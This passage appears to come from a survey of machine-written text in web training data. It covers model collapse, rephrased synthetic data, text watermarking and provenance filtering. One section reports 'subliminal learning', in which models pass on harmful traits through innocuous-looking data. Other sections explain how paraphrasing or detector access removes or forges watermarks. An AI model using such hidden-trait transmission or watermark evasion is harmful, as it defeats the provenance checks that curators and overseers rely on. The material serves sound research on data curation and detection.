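Here c² is the average squared difference between the true answers and the answers the synthetic source would give without noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so beyond some point a larger training set stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and give 1% as an example of a synthetic share that can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, puts the figure at 0.1%. Any fixed share of flawed data leaves some error that cannot be removed, so neither number is a threshold.

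The remaining error can be very small, though. If c² equals σ² and 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term matches the first only at 10,000 examples per input. If 24% is synthetic, they match at about 17. These ratios do not carry over to language models, but they show how much the synthetic share matters.

Because the formula squares the synthetic share, even an imperfect filter can help a lot. Cutting that share from 24% to 1.6% would make the formula's second term more than 200 times smaller, and cutting it only to 19% would still reduce the term by over a third. These estimates assume that the missed text is as inaccurate as the rest of the synthetic text. It may be more accurate, since detectors often miss pages that a person wrote and a chatbot lightly edited.

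Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from more data. They expected the improvement to eventually stop or become very slow, but the experiment did not show that directly.

In their theory, giving synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem unless the weight falls almost to zero. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same lasting error when training mixes real and synthetic examples, but proves that a two-stage schedule removes it. A developer would have to know which examples are synthetic to use such a schedule, so using one on web text would still depend on a detector.

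### Which assumptions fit the web

| Work | Human data | Errors in the synthetic data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded after the first model, or 10% kept | Each model adds its own | Clear decline, or slight decline with 10% kept |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept, in a growing training set | Each round adds random noise | Error stays bounded |
| Kazdan and colleagues, fixed-size sample | All kept, but each model sees only a sample | Each model adds its own | Slow decline that usually levels off |
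| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of a growing training set | A consistent error that more data does not reduce | Improvement stops |

The results of Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob are compatible. In Gerstgrasser's regression, a model's errors come from having too little data, so they shrink when every round has more examples, whereas the synthetic source in Dohmatob's regression stays wrong by the same amount however much data there is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also use "collapse" to mean that models keep getting worse over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that one model stops improving as its training set grows.

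Text on the web accumulates more than it is replaced, because old crawls remain available and people keep writing. The synthetic text also comes from many models. Kazdan and colleagues consider collapse unlikely under these conditions. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that collapse deserves attention but is not an imminent disaster.

AI text does replace some human text, because deduplication can keep a chatbot's rewrite of a page and discard the original. If popular chatbots make the same mistakes year after year, the web also fits Dohmatob's assumption that the error is consistent. The most likely effect for now is therefore slower improvement. Yunzhen Feng, a co-author of *Strong Model Collapse*, told the magazine that a model trained on carelessly mixed data can reach similar performance, but needs much more data and computing.

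### What deliberate synthetic text shows

Developers who add synthetic text on purpose often get better models. Niklaus and colleagues measured the effect while developing FinePhrase, their dataset of rephrased web pages. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half from high-scoring FineWeb pages, and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks. They also trained models on rephrased text alone:

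| Format of the rephrased text | Half rephrased, half original | Rephrased only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Questions and answers | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |

A model trained only on DCLM, the web corpus from the DataComp-LM project, scored 13.77, and one trained only on the high-scoring FineWeb pages scored 11.82. All four mixtures beat both, but when the original text was left out, only the mathematical format beat DCLM.

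The original text helped mostly on tests of everyday language and common sense. Even the mixtures did worse than DCLM on two of these, HellaSwag and PIQA, but they made large gains on tests such as SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the rephrased text resembling the tests in format.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare different proportions of rephrased and web text. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary English text. With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text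 settled at around 30%.

Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60–80% rephrased text. The different measures may explain part of the gap between this result and Kang and colleagues', since a test of predicting ordinary text doesn't measure how well a model has learned a question-and-answer format. The web text also differed. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages, so some of their speed-up may come from replacing bad pages with cleaner ones.

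Textbook-style text, which a model generated from keywords or outlines instead of rewriting a page, did much worse, and on its own it gave clearly higher loss than web text. When it made up a third of the training data, a 1-billion-parameter model benefited only after about 20 billion tokens. When it made up two-thirds, the model did worse than with web text alone. Kang and colleagues say the textbook results fit the pattern that model collapse theory predicts, but the results for rephrased text do not. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found that pretrained models did worse as the synthetic share of their training data grew. They recommend changing individual tokens in human text instead of generating whole documents.

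These experiments show that machine authorship alone doesn't make text harmful to a model, but they don't show that stray machine text on the web is harmless. When a developer rephrases a page, most of the facts come from that page, and the developer chooses the source, the instructions and the amount, and can discard bad results. When a site owner asks a chatbot for an article from a one-line prompt, the facts come from the model, which makes the page more like the textbook-style text.

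Other stray pages are closer to rephrased text, because a person wrote the draft and a chatbot polished it. A crawl therefore contains an unknown mixture of helpful and harmful AI text. The deliberate experiments also cover only one round, in which a model learns from a generator that never trained on its output. Hugging Face's comparison of web snapshots is closer to the real case and found no drastic harm, but those crawls contained little synthetic text.

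### Harms that average scores can hide

Synthetic text can be accurate and still make a corpus more uniform. Niklaus and colleagues compared math problems written by two models of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 texts from each, every Qwen 3 text had a separate problem and solution, as instructed, while only 68% of the SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's texts performed better. The researchers attribute this to what they call template collapse. Of the Qwen 3 texts, 115 opened with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

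That difference was large enough to affect benchmark scores. Losing a rare subject might not affect them, because few test questions cover it. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote both accumulation papers, told Communications of the ACM that such losses could erase less represented groups of people from a model's output. He added that researchers have not studied this well.

Repeated errors are another risk. If a chatbot gives many site owners the same wrong date, their articles may each word the error differently, so deduplication keeps them all. The next model then trains on what look like many independent confirmations. People also copy errors from each other, but they often copy the wording too, which makes the duplicates easier to remove. But Dolezal and colleagues have so far found no significant link between AI text and factual errors on the web.

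A pretrained model can also pick up the habits of an assistant before its developer has trained it to be one. This may improve its scores, as it perhaps did for DeepSeek's base model. But the developer then starts post-training with a model that has learned some of another company's choices about tone, caution and what to refuse. Researchers who use base models to study human writing would also get a less accurate picture of it. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is, partly because post-training obscures it.

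### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful behaviour spread in the same way through data that looked harmless, so no filter that checks the content of a text would catch it.

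The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model. It is therefore unlikely to matter much in ordinary pretraining, where a developer starts with random parameters and trains on text from many different models. It could matter if a developer continued to pretrain an existing model on new web pages, some of them written by chatbots built on that same model. According to Nature Asia's summary of the journal version of the study, the researchers tested only simple traits, and the mechanism is still unclear.

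The effect also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. In one test, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that had come before every training example, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does.

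Their explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, a curator has much more reason to worry about repeated errors and lost variety than about hidden traits in web text.

### Filtering for quality instead of origin

If some synthetic text helps and some harms, a curator could ignore who wrote a page and judge only whether it is accurate and useful. The theory partly supports this view. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that departs from the true distribution as synthetic, so a person's false claims would do the same damage as a machine's. If the synthetic answers were correct on average, c² would be zero and the lasting error would disappear.

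Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite low-scoring web pages as tutorials and mixed the results with an equal amount of high-scoring original text. A model trained on the mixture scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for one trained on the high-scoring text alone. A filter that caught all machine-written text would have removed the half that improved the model. In Drayson's experiment, too, weighting documents by a detector's score sometimes worked better than removing every synthetic one.

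Checking quality can also replace some of the protection that human text provides. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without enough real data, errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds, and proposes that models verify synthetic data themselves. Feng has tried having a model score text by its confidence in the word choices, then dropping the low-scoring text. He reports that the results vary, and that combining several models' scores or adding human judgments improves them.

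But quality is hard to judge on a web page. A program can check a calculation or run a piece of code, but it can't easily check an account of a village festival that only one site describes. Filtering by a model's confidence could remove the rare material that collapse threatens, because unusual facts and wording are less predictable. Existing quality classifiers may already give higher scores to chatbot-like prose.

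A more basic problem is that these methods judge one page at a time, so they can't measure variety across the whole corpus. A thousand sound articles with the same structure and examples could all pass. A filter that checked whether each text followed its instructions would have kept all of Qwen 3's texts and rejected about a third of SmolLM2's, even though SmolLM2's made the better training set.

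Knowing whether a page is machine-written is therefore useful even to a curator who does not object to machine text as such. A detector can identify the pages most likely to share a style and a set of mistakes. The curator could keep the best of these pages, up to a fixed share of the corpus, delete the rest, and check the ones kept for repeated openings and claims. The limit could be fairly loose for human drafts that a chatbot edited and much tighter for pages it wrote from scratch.

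## Watermarks and providers' own records

Detectors have to infer a text's origin from how it is written. A provider can make its model's text easier to identify by marking it as the model generates it, or by keeping a copy to compare with later.

Google researchers proposed watermarking in 2011 to keep a system's own output out of its training data, which is also why it interests curators today. Google trained its translation system partly on translated web pages, some of which were the system's own output. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) had the system choose between almost equally good translations according to a hidden rule. Google could then test web pages for traces of the rule and leave out its own translations. The mark survived small edits, but a stronger mark reduced translation quality more.

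Google ran the translator, knew the rule and chose the training data. Most curators today control only the training data, so they depend on other companies for the rest.

### How a watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random. A watermark puts a secret key in control of some of that randomness. In a well-known scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, each token involves three steps:

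1. A program combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
2. It slightly raises the scores of all green tokens.
3. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores, and the program divides the vocabulary afresh for the token after that.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". If the watermark labels "grey" as green here, the model is more likely to write it. After different words, "overcast" may be green instead, so readers don't notice a preference for either word.

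Anyone with the key can recreate the green lists and count the green tokens. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, and g of a text's T tokens are green, the test score is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Chance would produce about 100, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would have at least that many. In a text of 50 tokens with the same proportion of green, z is only 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 60 would reach.

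The false-flag rate follows from this calculation and doesn't depend on how people write. That is an advantage over style detectors such as Open Pangram, which wrongly flagged far more old web pages than its threshold was meant to allow. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta, reports a test on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages in which the false-flag rate never exceeded the intended level. The test counted each repeated sequence of tokens only once, because a recurring phrase gets the same score every time and would look like additional evidence. Curators would need the same precaution for web pages, which often repeat menus and standard wording.

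### SynthID-Text and other watermarks in use

Favouring green tokens shifts the model's word probabilities, which can make the text worse. Newer schemes leave the probabilities unchanged on average. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's watermarking paper, explained how in an interview with 樊晓丽 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The chance across all keys is still 50%, but someone who knows the key can check whether the text favours the words that key made more likely.

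SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, watermarks text by choosing tokens through a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities, for example "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". A key and the preceding tokens determine whether each word gets a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, with 1 beating 0 and ties broken at random. The winners go on to another round with newly assigned numbers, and the model outputs the final winner. Over all the rounds, the chosen words have more 1s in marked text than in unmarked text, where 1s and 0s are about equally common.

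*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text in close to 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Google released the watermarking code in October 2024. Search Engine Journal reports that Google watermarks text from the Gemini app and website.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. By early December, the three companies' arrangements were:

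| Provider | Text with a watermark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and website | The public detector released in October 2026 is for images and videos |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API and cloud partners | Approved organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, phased in from October; API worldwide if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

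The details about Google's detector come from Romero (2026), *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, and those about OpenAI come from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

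### Watermarks as a filter for training data

Unlike a style detector, a watermark test doesn't get weaker when new models write differently, because it looks for a pattern set by a key. Muse-Glimmer got past detectors built on Meta's earlier models, but a watermark would have been as easy to find in its text as in text from those models, provided Meta had used one and the text left similar freedom in word choice.

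Filtering can't gradually weaken a watermark either. If a filter removes all marked pages, the next model trains only on unmarked text, but its provider still adds a mark when the model generates text. But the synthetic pages that remain would increasingly come from models without a watermark.

Open-weight models are the main weakness, because anyone can download one and run it without a watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained models to produce watermarked text without a special program choosing the words, so a developer could build the watermark into an open model before releasing it. But the models lost this ability when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary text, which any user of an open model can do.

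Much commercial output is also unmarked. A company that generates web pages through OpenAI's API publishes unmarked text unless it turns on the watermark, and ChatGPT adds no mark by default for users outside the EU. Most machine-written pages from before 2026 have no watermark, and providers can't add one afterwards.

These gaps limit what even a good test can do. Suppose 24% of pages are synthetic, half of those have a mark that the curator can test for, and the test catches 80% of the marked pages. The test then catches 40% of all synthetic pages. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, about 16% of the pages left after filtering would still be synthetic.

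The test would be more useful alongside a style detector. In an earlier example, a detector caught only 27% of a new model's pages. If that model's provider used a watermark and the watermark test caught 80% of the pages, the two together would catch about 85%, assuming they miss pages independently of each other.

### Who has the keys

Each provider's test detects only that provider's mark, so a curator would need access to several tests, and each extra test would add some false flags. Anthropic gives access to groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that need to check marks on their own Claude output. A rival developer that wants to clean a web crawl doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. OpenAI decides on applications for access case by case.

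*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) shows that an attacker with access to a watermark detector can use its outputs to remove a mark from a text or forge one, which gives providers a reason to be careful about publishing detectors. The paper proposes using two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. The provider would check disputed texts with both keys, and in tests this caught most of the forgeries that passed the public detector. Access to the public detector made removing a mark only slightly easier.

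*DHMark* (2026) addresses forgery differently, by letting outsiders verify a mark that only the provider can create. Forgery matters much less to a curator than to someone accused of using a chatbot, since a forged mark would at worst remove one human page from the corpus. A public detector of the first kind would therefore be enough for filtering if it could handle billions of pages.

The computing required shouldn't prevent that. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token for their simplest test, which uses no language model. At that speed, testing 15 trillion tokens would take about 29,000 hours, roughly half the GPU time estimated earlier for Open Pangram. A more sensitive version gives extra weight to places where several words could plausibly have come next. It needs a small language model to find those places and would take about 480,000 hours.

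A provider can already use its own watermark key to detect its models' text in the data it crawls, as Google wanted to do with translations in 2011. Sander and colleagues list this among the purposes of watermarking. It would keep text from the provider's earlier models out of its training data, but not text from other companies' models.

### Short, edited and mixed pages

Even with access to every key, a curator would miss many marked pages. OpenAI's test caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-flag rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on answers in five languages that averaged about 150 tokens. They caught 63.3% of them at a stricter false-flag rate of 0.1%. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had not published error rates for its watermark.

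Mathematics is harder to watermark because a watermark requires a choice between words, and mathematics leaves little choice. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code also leaves little choice, although its comments can carry a watermark.

Small edits can make watermarked text much harder to detect. When OpenAI replaced 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms, the catch rate fell from 92% to 66%. With 25% replaced, it fell to 17%. One reason is that the preceding tokens are used to work out which choice the watermark favoured. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, each choice depended on the three tokens before it, so changing one token can spoil the evidence from that token and the next three. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, about 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the evidence survives,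 compared with 0.75⁴, or 32%, if the editor changes a quarter. In the example with 130 green tokens, z would fall from 4.2 to about 2.8 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. OpenAI's method may use a different number of preceding tokens, but the same problem affects any watermark that relies on them.

Anthropic acknowledges that a full rewrite removes the watermark, so paraphrasing programs, which already weaken style detectors, would also defeat this test. If someone uses another company's chatbot to rewrite marked text, the new version may have that company's watermark, but an open-weight model would usually leave none.

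A short watermarked passage can be hard to detect in a long page. Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens inside human-written Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. A second version of the test, which searches for the section with the strongest signal, still found the watermark in documents of 12,000 tokens. It also became unreliable when they split the watermarked text into five pieces of about 80 tokens each and spread them through 8,000 tokens. A filter that locates the watermarked section could also delete it and keep the rest of the page.

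Watermark tests and style detectors also give different results on edited pages. When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, nearly all the words are still the person's, so the text has little or no mark. Pangram's commercial detector flagged most of the scientific abstracts that a model had lightly edited. A curator who wants to keep human ideas would therefore lose fewer such pages with a watermark test. But a translation by Claude has a full mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. A filter that deletes all marked text would delete human articles that a site owner had translated with Claude.

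### Traces in trained models

If watermarked text gets past a filter, a provider may still be able to detect afterwards that a model was trained on it. The watermark's key determines a set of words that appear slightly more often in the marked text than in ordinary text, and a model trained on the marked text learns to use those words more often too. Researchers call such text "radioactive".

The trace can be far too weak to detect on one page but clear across many. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a trained model picks green tokens 50.5% of the time. A 200-token page would have about 101 green tokens and a z-score of 0.14, so a filter wouldn't wrongly flag it as marked. A million tokens from the same model would include about 505,000 green tokens and have a z-score of 10.

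*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) tested the idea by fine-tuning models on instructions and answers that a watermarked model had written. The key holder checked whether the fine-tuned model's word choices agreed with the key more often than expected by chance. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. A model that had never trained on marked text would produce such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests. The strength of the trace depended on the watermark, its share of the training data and how the model was fine-tuned. Without a watermark, the researchers found it hard to show in realistic conditions that a model had trained on another model's text.

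In 2026, Sander and colleagues extended this to models trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, and reported that TextSeal's watermark also carries over to the new model. They wanted to catch companies that copy a model by training on its answers without permission.

A curator could use the same test to check a filter by training one small model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. If a provider's mark leaves an equally strong trace in both, the filter is probably not removing much of that provider's text. The p-value alone doesn't give the amount of marked text, but the curator could estimate it by training more models on known mixtures and comparing the traces. The provider would have to run the test or share its key.

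It isn't clear how well this works for ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning concentrates on a small set of examples, while a web corpus spreads one provider's marked text among trillions of other tokens. Later training could also remove the trace, since *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that fine-tuning on ordinary text removed a learned watermark. Its models also needed many more examples to learn watermarks that barely change word probabilities, which is the kind used on Gemini and Claude text. TextSeal is also of this kind, but it still left a trace. So although a positive test is good evidence that marked text got through, a negative one may only mean that the trace was too weak.

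### Looking text up in a provider's records

A provider could also keep everything its models write and compare suspicious texts with its records. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed this in the 2023 paper that introduced the DIPPER paraphraser. Their system searches the stored texts for one with a similar meaning, and flags the new text if the match is close enough. Paraphrasing changes the words but usually keeps the meaning, so it weakens this method much less than it weakens a watermark. With 15 million stored texts, the system caught 80–97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while flagging 1% of human-written texts.

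At a billion answers a day, a large chatbot provider's records for one year would be about 24,000 times as large as the database in the experiment. Storing them could be feasible, since a numerical summary of each answer's meaning might take 1,500 bytes, or about 550 terabytes a year in total. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because human text is more likely to resemble something in a larger database. The provider would have to require closer matches to limit false flags, and would then miss more paraphrases. Some human text would still match closely by coincidence, because many people write about the same news or explain the same concept.

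A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. If someone asks a chatbot to correct an article and then publishes it, the stored answer will match the page even though the person wrote nearly all of it. A chatbot may also repeat a passage from an older page written by a person. The curator could rule out some of these cases by comparing the date of the answer with the earliest known date of the page.

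Privacy is probably the hardest problem. People give chatbots medical questions, private letters and company documents, and a permanent record of the answers would reveal much of this. The provider could store only numerical summaries, but these still represent what the answers mean, and a search would show whether the record contains an answer like a given text. A provider that promises to delete a conversation would also have to delete its record, and searches would then miss those answers. The curator would have to send billions of pages to a competitor, revealing what its next model will train on. A watermark test needs no record of conversations, and Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user.

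Like watermarks, lookup can't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers. It would work best for a provider that filters its own models' output from its training data.

### What the law requires

Providers began to mark text widely in 2026 mainly because of the EU. The laws of China and California have different coverage:

| Law | In force since | Does it cover text? | Can a data curator read the mark? |
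|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems | Yes | Only with access to the provider's detector, if the mark is a watermark with a secret key |
| China's labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Yes, if the visible notice or file data is still there |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No | Does not apply to text |

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Around 190 organisations have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the code leaves out texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words), which would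 exclude many product descriptions and forum replies.

Neither the article nor the access rules that Anthropic describes gives developers a right to test their training data. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes accessibility and interoperability among its criteria for judging marking techniques. It defines interoperability as whether one detection system could work for all providers and technologies, and a curator would need such a system. The software engineer Sean Goedecke expects the EU to eventually require providers to offer free checks to every EU citizen. But a provider could offer checks of single texts and still refuse to scan a whole crawl.

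California requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in images, video and audio. The law doesn't cover text, as the think tank CEPA points out. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

China requires AI-written text to carry a visible label, which is a written notice, and a hidden one, which is information about the provider in the file's metadata. Neither depends on a secret key, so a curator could easily search a crawl for the notices. But anyone who copies the text can leave out the notice, and the metadata doesn't carry over when someone pastes a paragraph from the file into a web page.

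## Choosing training text by date and source

Detectors, watermarks and lookup are all used to establish whether a model wrote a text. A curator can avoid that question by choosing text by when it first existed and who published it. Date and publisher don't depend on style, so a new model's text can't pass a date rule the way Muse-Glimmer's text passed older detectors.

### What an archive's date proves

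Common Crawl records when it captured each page, so a capture from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's writing. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge researcher quoted in Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, is "fairly confident" that data collected before 2022 has little or no contamination from generative AI. That data isn't perfectly clean, because some text from earlier models and translation programs was already online.

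A date printed on a page is much weaker evidence than the date an outside archive captured it, because the site owner controls the printed date. An owner can backdate a new article, or have a chatbot rewrite an old one and keep the original date. A capture date normally errs only by being later than the date of writing, so a cut-off rule may discard human text but normally won't let in new machine text. For example, the rule would discard a page that a person wrote in 2010 if the crawler first found it in 2025.

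Choosing text by date relies on the archive's records being right. *dendro lowbackground*, a small dataset of scientific abstracts, gives a date by which each text already existed and names the archive that recorded it. If the date comes from only one archive, the entry carries a warning, because anyone who tampered with that archive could change the date.

A curator also has to keep the archived copy of a page as well as its address, because the address may now hold different text. When Olmo 3's developers found several near-copies, they kept the latest. Keeping the earliest would save human originals that a chatbot later polished, but it would also preserve outdated prices, laws and names of office-holders. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) kept near-copies from different months by default, partly because removing them can delete pages on which a few key facts have changed.

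Their dataset contains 29 trillion tokens from 114 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from May 2013 to July 2024, so most of it is from before ChatGPT. The amount of distinct old text is probably much smaller than 29 trillion tokens, because the same page can be counted in many snapshots. Deduplication across snapshots removed three-quarters of Olmo 3's documents. Recent large models have trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), so the distinct old text may not be enough to train one.

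The web text from the DataComp-LM project, a widely used corpus, ends in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a model trained on it performed better than one trained on high-scoring pages from the newer FineWeb.

A developer can also reduce the share of synthetic text without a detector by mixing old and new text. If 70% of a corpus comes from pages captured before November 2022 and 30% from a snapshot that is 24% synthetic, about 7% of the whole is synthetic. That is slightly less than would remain after filtering a corpus of only new English pages with Open Pangram.

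### What older text costs

A model trained only on old text doesn't know about later events. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much this matters. They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, on versions of a web corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years.

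On average, each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points, and the correlation between the gap and the drop was 0.61. Scores fell by 0.59 and 0.73 points a year on the two news tasks, but by only 0.23 on the science task. Fine-tuning on examples from the right period didn't make up for the old pretraining text. If the drop is steady, text that is four years out of date would reduce scores by about 1.6 points. Models with 20 million parameters showed no such clear effect, so the drop may be larger for today's much larger models, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

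A more recent measurement found the same pattern. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora. They calculated how much worse a model did on another year's text than the model trained on that year:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. The excess loss ΔL grew smoothly with the gap between the two years. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text, as happens with a cut-off date.

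Some of this loss may not matter to a curator who wants to avoid machine text. Recent pages contain more chatbot prose, and a model trained without any will be worse at predicting it. But that can't explain the whole effect, because the effect also appeared in the DataComp-LM corpus, which ends before chatbots became common.

Letting a model look things up may not fully make up for outdated training text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' accuracy fell substantially on questions from 2020 to 2024. Accuracy fell faster for events after the training data ended, and it still declined when the models could consult retrieved documents.

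How much a date cut-off harms a model depends on the subject. In the *TiC-LM* experiments, Li and colleagues updated models month by month and compared different mixtures of new and old text. Old text helped on mathematics and on NumPy, a mature programming library, but hurt on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. A curator could therefore apply a strict cut-off to stable subjects and look for trustworthy recent sources on the rest.

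A cut-off also leaves out people who started publishing later, along with new slang and communities. Earlier crawls missed many people who were already online. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct sites in their corpora doubled or tripled in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* warns that a need for pre-2022 data could protect the companies that already have it from competition. Common Crawl's old snapshots are open to everyone, so the concern applies mainly to private crawls and licensed collections.

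### Sites where machine text is rarer

For recent text, a curator can favour sites that publish little machine writing. Visokay and colleagues compared sites by web address and by centrality, which is high when many other well-linked sites link to a site. These are their estimates for August 2026:

| Pages | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites (top 0.001% of domains) | 11.6% |
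| Least central sites (bottom 90% of domains) | 27.5% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .com | 29.5% |

Choosing only the most central sites leaves about as much synthetic text as deleting the English pages that Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag, which would leave 11.8%. But the detectors would keep about 86% of the pages, while the most central sites have only 2.7%. The top 1% of domains have 29% of the pages, but roughly 18% of those would be synthetic, judging from the researchers' figures. Pages on .gov and .edu sites contain less synthetic text than the 8.5% that Open Pangram would leave, but more than the 1% that the best commercial detectors might leave.

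Centrality is an imperfect guide to editorial standards. The top group includes Harvard, the European Union and the Financial Times, but also platforms such as Wix, Yahoo and WordPress.org. The ending of a web address is more informative, and the differences largely remain across pages with the same mix of language, length and centrality. For that mix, the shares are 7.5% for .gov, 7.0% for .edu and 26.4% for .com. The .gov and .edu figures are less certain because many combinations in the mix don't occur on those sites, so the model had to predict their shares.

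The figures for official sites may be slightly too high. The same model estimated about 1.8% for .gov and 1.2% for .edu in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, so some of the current 6% is probably human writing counted as AI text despite the correction for detector errors. But such errors can't easily explain the increase since then. In early 2024, the shares were still only 2.5% and 2.1%. A list of trusted sites therefore needs regular checks, unlike a capture from 2019, whose text doesn't change.

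Having an editor doesn't guarantee human writing either. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025, of which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. They also mention a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in 2026. The organisers put it under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter remains unsettled. Editors and juries usually can't tell who composed a text any better than a curator can.

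### Paying for text and choosing documented sources

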